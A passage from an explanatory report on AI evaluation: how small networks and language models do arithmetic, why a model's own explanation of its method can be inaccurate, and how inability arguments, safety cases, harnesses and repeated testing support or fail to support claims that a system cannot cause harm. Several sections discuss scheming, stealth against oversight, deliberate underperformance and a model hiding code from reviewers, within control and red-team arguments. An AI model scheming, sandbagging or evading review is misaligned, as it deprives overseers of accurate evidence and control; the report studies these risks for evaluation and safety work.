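1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
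2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A total beyond a full turn comes back round the circle, just as hours do on a clock.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

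A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the two scores add up to about 2 for the correct answer and close to 0 for the wrong one.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies from its outputs reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple formulas based on the method, and accuracy did not change.

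The same measurements showed how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, although its results on unseen sums stayed poor. Between 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. A training rule called weight decay, which penalises large internal values, probably drove the change, because the rotation method needs smaller values than memorisation does.

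An evaluator who tested the network on unseen sums at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training data. The network had largely learned the general rule by then, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers still severely interfered with that rule.

The finished network also shows that a model can see examples repeatedly without memorising them. It had seen every training sum thousands of times, so a search for copies in the training data would have flagged all of them, but it worked them out by the same method it used for sums it had never seen.

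### Partial heuristics in language models

Language models seem to do arithmetic much less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity during an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. The component was important if this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38.

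About 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, was active when a subtraction's result was between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely.

No single pattern gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has all three properties. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

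They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model still got many of the matching problems right because other patterns also supported the correct answer.

This mechanism is neither a general rule nor a store of memorised outputs. It works on many problems the model has never seen, so a test that changes the numbers would not flag it as memorisation. It also fails on some problems for no obvious reason. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Someone who sees only the model's answers could mistake these failures for occasional slips by a system that has the rule.

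Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of patterns themselves, so they may have imposed human ideas on the models. The models they studied process a number such as 226 as one unit, which makes it hard to use the school method of adding column by column. Models that process each digit separately may work differently.

Other researchers have found that language models use circles much like those in the small network. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model represents these numbers with circular features. IAIFI, a research institute, describes work at MIT in which models represented numbers as spirals when adding them.

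Nikankin and colleagues think such features are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, since a neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Researchers have not settled whether the model combines these repeating patterns by one procedure, as the small network does, or uses them as many separate clues.

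### When a model explains its own method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. The second part used a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two parts gave 95.

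When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from text written by people, separately from its own way of adding.

A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a system used the method described. An agent that repairs the Checkmk fault and then explains it perfectly may have worked out the explanation only after the repair.

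The tracing also shows that memorised facts can be part of a more general method. In a review of the study, the blogger ht0324 compares the last-digit feature to a memorised multiplication table. Similarly, children who add in columns can use the remembered fact that 6 + 9 is 15 to work out 36 + 59 without having memorised the answer.

### From small models to large ones

The rotation method was found in networks trained on one task, and not all small networks use it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 result that networks without attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different parts of its input, can learn modular addition without the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and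 the same kind of trigonometric method in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

Grokking also depends on the conditions of training. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it did not occur without weight decay or some similar constraint. When they supplied enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on seen and unseen sums together.

A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, so it may be less likely to develop a single clean method. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in training and found that its arithmetic heuristics accumulated gradually. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

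Size may also change how a model works. Anthropic compared the features that models use for the same idea in different languages and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of them across languages as a smaller model did. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much a larger one applies what it learns in one language to another.

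A single large model may also have several ways to do the same task. Nikankin and colleagues studied answers the model gave in one step. A current model can instead write out the column method or run a program, and its one-step heuristics may then have little effect on the result. An evaluator who wants to know how a system adds should therefore examine it with the tools and reasoning it will have when deployed.

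## What failure on a sub-skill test proves

When a system fails a test of one sub-skill, its developer may want to conclude that it cannot cause a particular harm. The inability argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Causing the harm by a certain route requires a certain sub-skill.
2. The test measures that sub-skill.
3. The evaluators gave the system its best chance.
4. The system failed.
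5. So the system cannot cause the harm by that route.

Suppose one way into a power company's network is through an unpublished software flaw. A model that cannot find such flaws cannot get in this way, but it might still get in with a stolen password. To show that the model cannot get in at all, the developer needs a separate argument for every other route (each route is a branch under an OR gate).

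Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind such arguments:

- The capability graph is complete. It includes every capability that could let the system cause harm in the setting.
- The tests are complete. They cover every capability in the graph, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tests are relevant. The tasks are realistic enough for the results to predict what the system will do in use.
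- The elicitation is sufficient. The evaluators came close to the system's best possible performance, or know how to estimate it from what they saw.

They know of no agreed procedure for showing that a capability graph is complete. They also mention that a developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a capability without testing it. GPT-2's design, for example, shows that it cannot process audio. This kind of argument is weaker for current agents, which might obtain a missing tool themselves.

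### Whether the harm requires the sub-skill

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a *safety case* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind argued that a model with goals its developers did not intend could cause severe harm within the company only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. If that is right, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of these abilities.

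*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not expert concealment.

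CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose losses were too small for the reviewers to count as severe. They set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could do the same on purpose. But they weaken Google DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth. A model that could get one damaging change approved might not have to hide anything for long.

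The reviewers also judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the analysis they found missing may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

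### Zero successes in 30 trials

What a failure proves depends on how often a system that has the sub-skill would fail the same test. Suppose evaluators initially give a system a 50% chance of having the sub-skill, and assume that a system without it always fails. If a system with the sub-skill would pass 90% of the time, one failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the test is badly set up and a system with the sub-skill would pass only 20% of the time, one failure lowers it only to 44%.

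Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a bad setup. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system has the sub-skill, and a 20% chance that the test harness prevents even a capable system from ever passing. Then the probability that the system has the sub-skill will stay above 16%, however many times it fails.

Even with a good harness, a series of failures is compatible with a low rate of success. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the results leave open at 95% confidence:

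| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate. After zero successes in 30 trials, the true rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 30 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

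The bound applies only to the kind of trial the evaluator ran. Thirty runs on one item provide little evidence about other items, and a better harness or a larger budget could raise the success rate well above the bound.

### The system's best chance

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show what a system can do but cannot set an upper limit on its abilities. Its main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. It would therefore have been wrong to argue from the first result that the model lacked this ability.

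A small budget can have the same effect. AISI points out that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may only mean that the run was too short. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million.

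The amount of elicitation needed depends on who might misuse the system. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators were better than any attacker at getting results from the system. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match states. Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model on the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or somebody steals them.

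Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This is right for a quick test with a basic harness. But if a model still failed with a harness as effective as Project Naptime, a large budget and training on similar tasks, the failure would be much better evidence, at least about what the model could do for attackers with fewer resources than the evaluators.

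### Substitutes for a missing sub-skill

A system that really lacks a sub-skill may still cause the harm in question because something else supplies that skill. A calculator can do a model's arithmetic, and a person can do the laboratory work that the model can't physically do. When the concern is misuse, the threat already includes that person.

People can also change the model. Balesni and colleagues note that somebody could train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could not have devised. In that case, a planning test would be a poor measure of the danger.

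A model that fails a sub-skill test can still help complete the full task if another model has the missing skill. Suppose one model can find a flaw in a program but can't exploit it, and another can exploit flaws but can't find them. An evaluator who tested each model alone would conclude that neither could complete the attack, yet an attacker could use both.

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails several component tests might improve enough during the task to pass them all, by learning from examples, instructions or its own attempts.

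The harness can make a particularly large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover each game's rules and goals. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry notes forward and decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of relying on the model's visible notes.

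| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at every level GPT-6 Astra scored at least 35 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness. An evaluator who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that the model often couldn't work out the rules of a new game. The Provider Adapter results show that it could, as long as it kept track of what it had already worked out.

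OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that favours its models, and it didn't report how much each change contributed. But the loss of earlier reasoning plausibly explains the lower score, since a model without it has to work out the game again at each turn.

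The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

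The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but for an inability argument, the evaluator should use the best harness that the system or its users could realistically have. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, which let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. The model built its own tools, including a program for finding a way through a maze. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is what matters if an attacker can give the model the same tools.

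Companies that build products on a model face this problem whenever they add tools or memory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model, but that model developers do not currently provide one. Even if developers did, a test that the model failed on its own might need to be repeated in the finished product.

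### A safety case template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write out a complete inability argument. The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also records *side-claims*, which are assumptions that connect one step to the next, and *defeaters*, which are ways the argument could fail.

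The template first separates conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer chooses risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a person with technical skills but no cyber expertise uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system must not raise this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

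| Step | Main claim | Side-claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the objective to risk models | The system does not enable the selected attacks | The developer selected the right attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| From risk models to proxy tasks | The system does not lift the non-expert to apprentice level on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges | The challenges and pass marks reflect real attacks | Evaluators choose tasks the system does badly on |
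| From proxy tasks to evaluation | The system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | The evaluators brought out its full ability | Attackers have better training data or unpublished techniques |

The side-claim about the challenges concerns construct validity. To support it, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking experts and measuring how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges. However, volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers, which could make the baselines too low or the system's help seem smaller than it is.

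A score below the apprentice baseline does not prove that a system is below apprentice level if the test is small. Suppose apprentices solve 20% of the challenges and the system solves 3 of 30. Its score is 10%, but its true success rate could be as high as about 24% at 95% confidence. The evaluator would need to test the system on more challenges before claiming that it is worse than apprentices.

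Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest harmful attacks, because a system that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that people and AI systems find the same attacks easy. A system might fail at an attack that requires a convincing phone call and still find a flaw that most human specialists would miss. The template also sets its threshold by skill level, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to account better for systems that increase the scale or frequency of attacks people can already carry out.

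Novel attacks need a different argument, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the system offline quickly. Any attack that isn't conventional counts as novel, so the two categories cover every attack. But the claim about novel attacks rests on the developer's ability to respond rather than on the system's inability to carry them out. Harm could spread before anyone notices it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

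### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how confident a developer could be in part of this template. They took the claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. In the details they added, the developer detects the attack within one day, updates the safety case within five, and shuts the system down within one more. With the side-claims, this small part of the argument has seven components.

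If all seven components must hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole claim is only about 70%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% on questions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system, and a full safety case has many more components.

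They also used a more cautious method, which adds the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. With 1% doubt about each of seven components, the total doubt is at most 7%, even if the components are not independent. With less certain components, the total can exceed 100%, and the method then gives no assurance.

Both calculations can penalise a careful developer. Writing down an assumption lowers the calculated confidence, even though the argument depends on that assumption whether or not it is written down. A low figure may therefore come from a thorough safety case, and figures from two cases with different levels of detail are not comparable.

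Separate lines of evidence can raise confidence in a claim. If two arguments for it each have an 80% chance of being sound and would fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. This calculation would not apply to two sets of cyber challenges run in the same weak harness, because the harness could cause the model to fail both sets.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to play 40 kinds of expert, then averaged the answers. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 73% for attackers having better training data than the evaluators. The eighth defeater, that a system may deliberately underperform even after training on correct examples, was put at 19%.

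These estimates are weak evidence. Fifty copies of one small model make the same mistakes, and the narrow range may just reflect how the model answers vague questions. The method did well on 100 forecasting questions with clear yes-or-no answers, but few defeaters are that clear. The multiplication is more useful because it shows that many small doubts can seriously weaken a long argument, whatever the exact probabilities are.

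### When systems pass the component tests

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers mostly relied on inability arguments, which depend on a system having failed a test. Many of those arguments no longer work for the strongest models, because these models no longer fail the tests. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of AISI's longest isolated cyber tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber test.

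A system that passes the component tests may still fail a whole attack, so a developer could base the inability argument on a longer task instead. But that argument works only if the system fails reliably. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower attack in three of ten runs. If an attacker can retry a harmful task, a success rate like that is evidence that the system has the capability.

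The argument is still useful for weaker models, and for strong ones when the claim is narrow. A developer might show that a model could not help a novice complete a particular attack with commonly available tools, because the developer's evaluators can realistically outdo a novice. The same claim would be much harder to make about a state, which might have private data and years to work on a harness. Anthropic's claim that its models fall below CB-2 is also narrow.

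*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer that can't rule out a capability can assume the system has it and apply safeguards, as Anthropic did with CB-1.

The developer then needs what Balesni and colleagues call a *control argument*, an argument that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, tests this by trying to defeat the safeguards. Sub-skill tests can help the red team choose where to attack. If a system is good at hiding code from reviewers, for instance, the team should test the review process especially hard. But the red team must be better at defeating safeguards than the system is, so the developer faces the problem of sufficient elicitation again, this time with the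 red team.

### How often to repeat the tests

A failed test is evidence about one version of a system at one time. According to the external reviewers, Google DeepMind set an alert threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro below the dangerous level. If a model stayed under the threshold, the company assumed that models developed before the next regular test would not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the same abilities, because a model that is aware of its situation is also more useful. They want a safety case to include the observations that would invalidate it.

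Balesni and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals of general capability, for example after each fixed increase in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. If a new design produces an unexpectedly large jump, they suggest also testing smaller versions of the model to fill the gap. Spacing tests by capability is better than spacing them only by time, because a company may make little progress in one quarter and a lot in the next.

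Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and the harmful task is eight times longer than the model can manage now. This safety margin would last three doublings, or a year, so testing every six months might be enough. But if someone built a harness that quadrupled the length of task the model could complete, only one doubling, or four months, would remain, and the next test could come two months too late.

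A developer should therefore repeat the tests after any change that could supply a missing sub-skill, including new tools, longer memory, a better harness or a much larger token budget. It should also repeat them when somebody finds a new method of attack, even if the model has not changed.

Early warning tests assume that a system will acquire some easier ability well before the dangerous one, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that a single improvement in training could produce both at once. More frequent tests would then detect the dangerous ability sooner, but still only after it had appeared. Testing only before public release may also be too late if the developer already uses the model internally.

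Repeated testing is less useful for a model with public weights. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it after a worrying result, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using it and improving its harness. Goemans and colleagues therefore think a safety case for a model with public weights needs more foresight. The evaluators have to leave a margin for tools and techniques that don't exist when they run the test.
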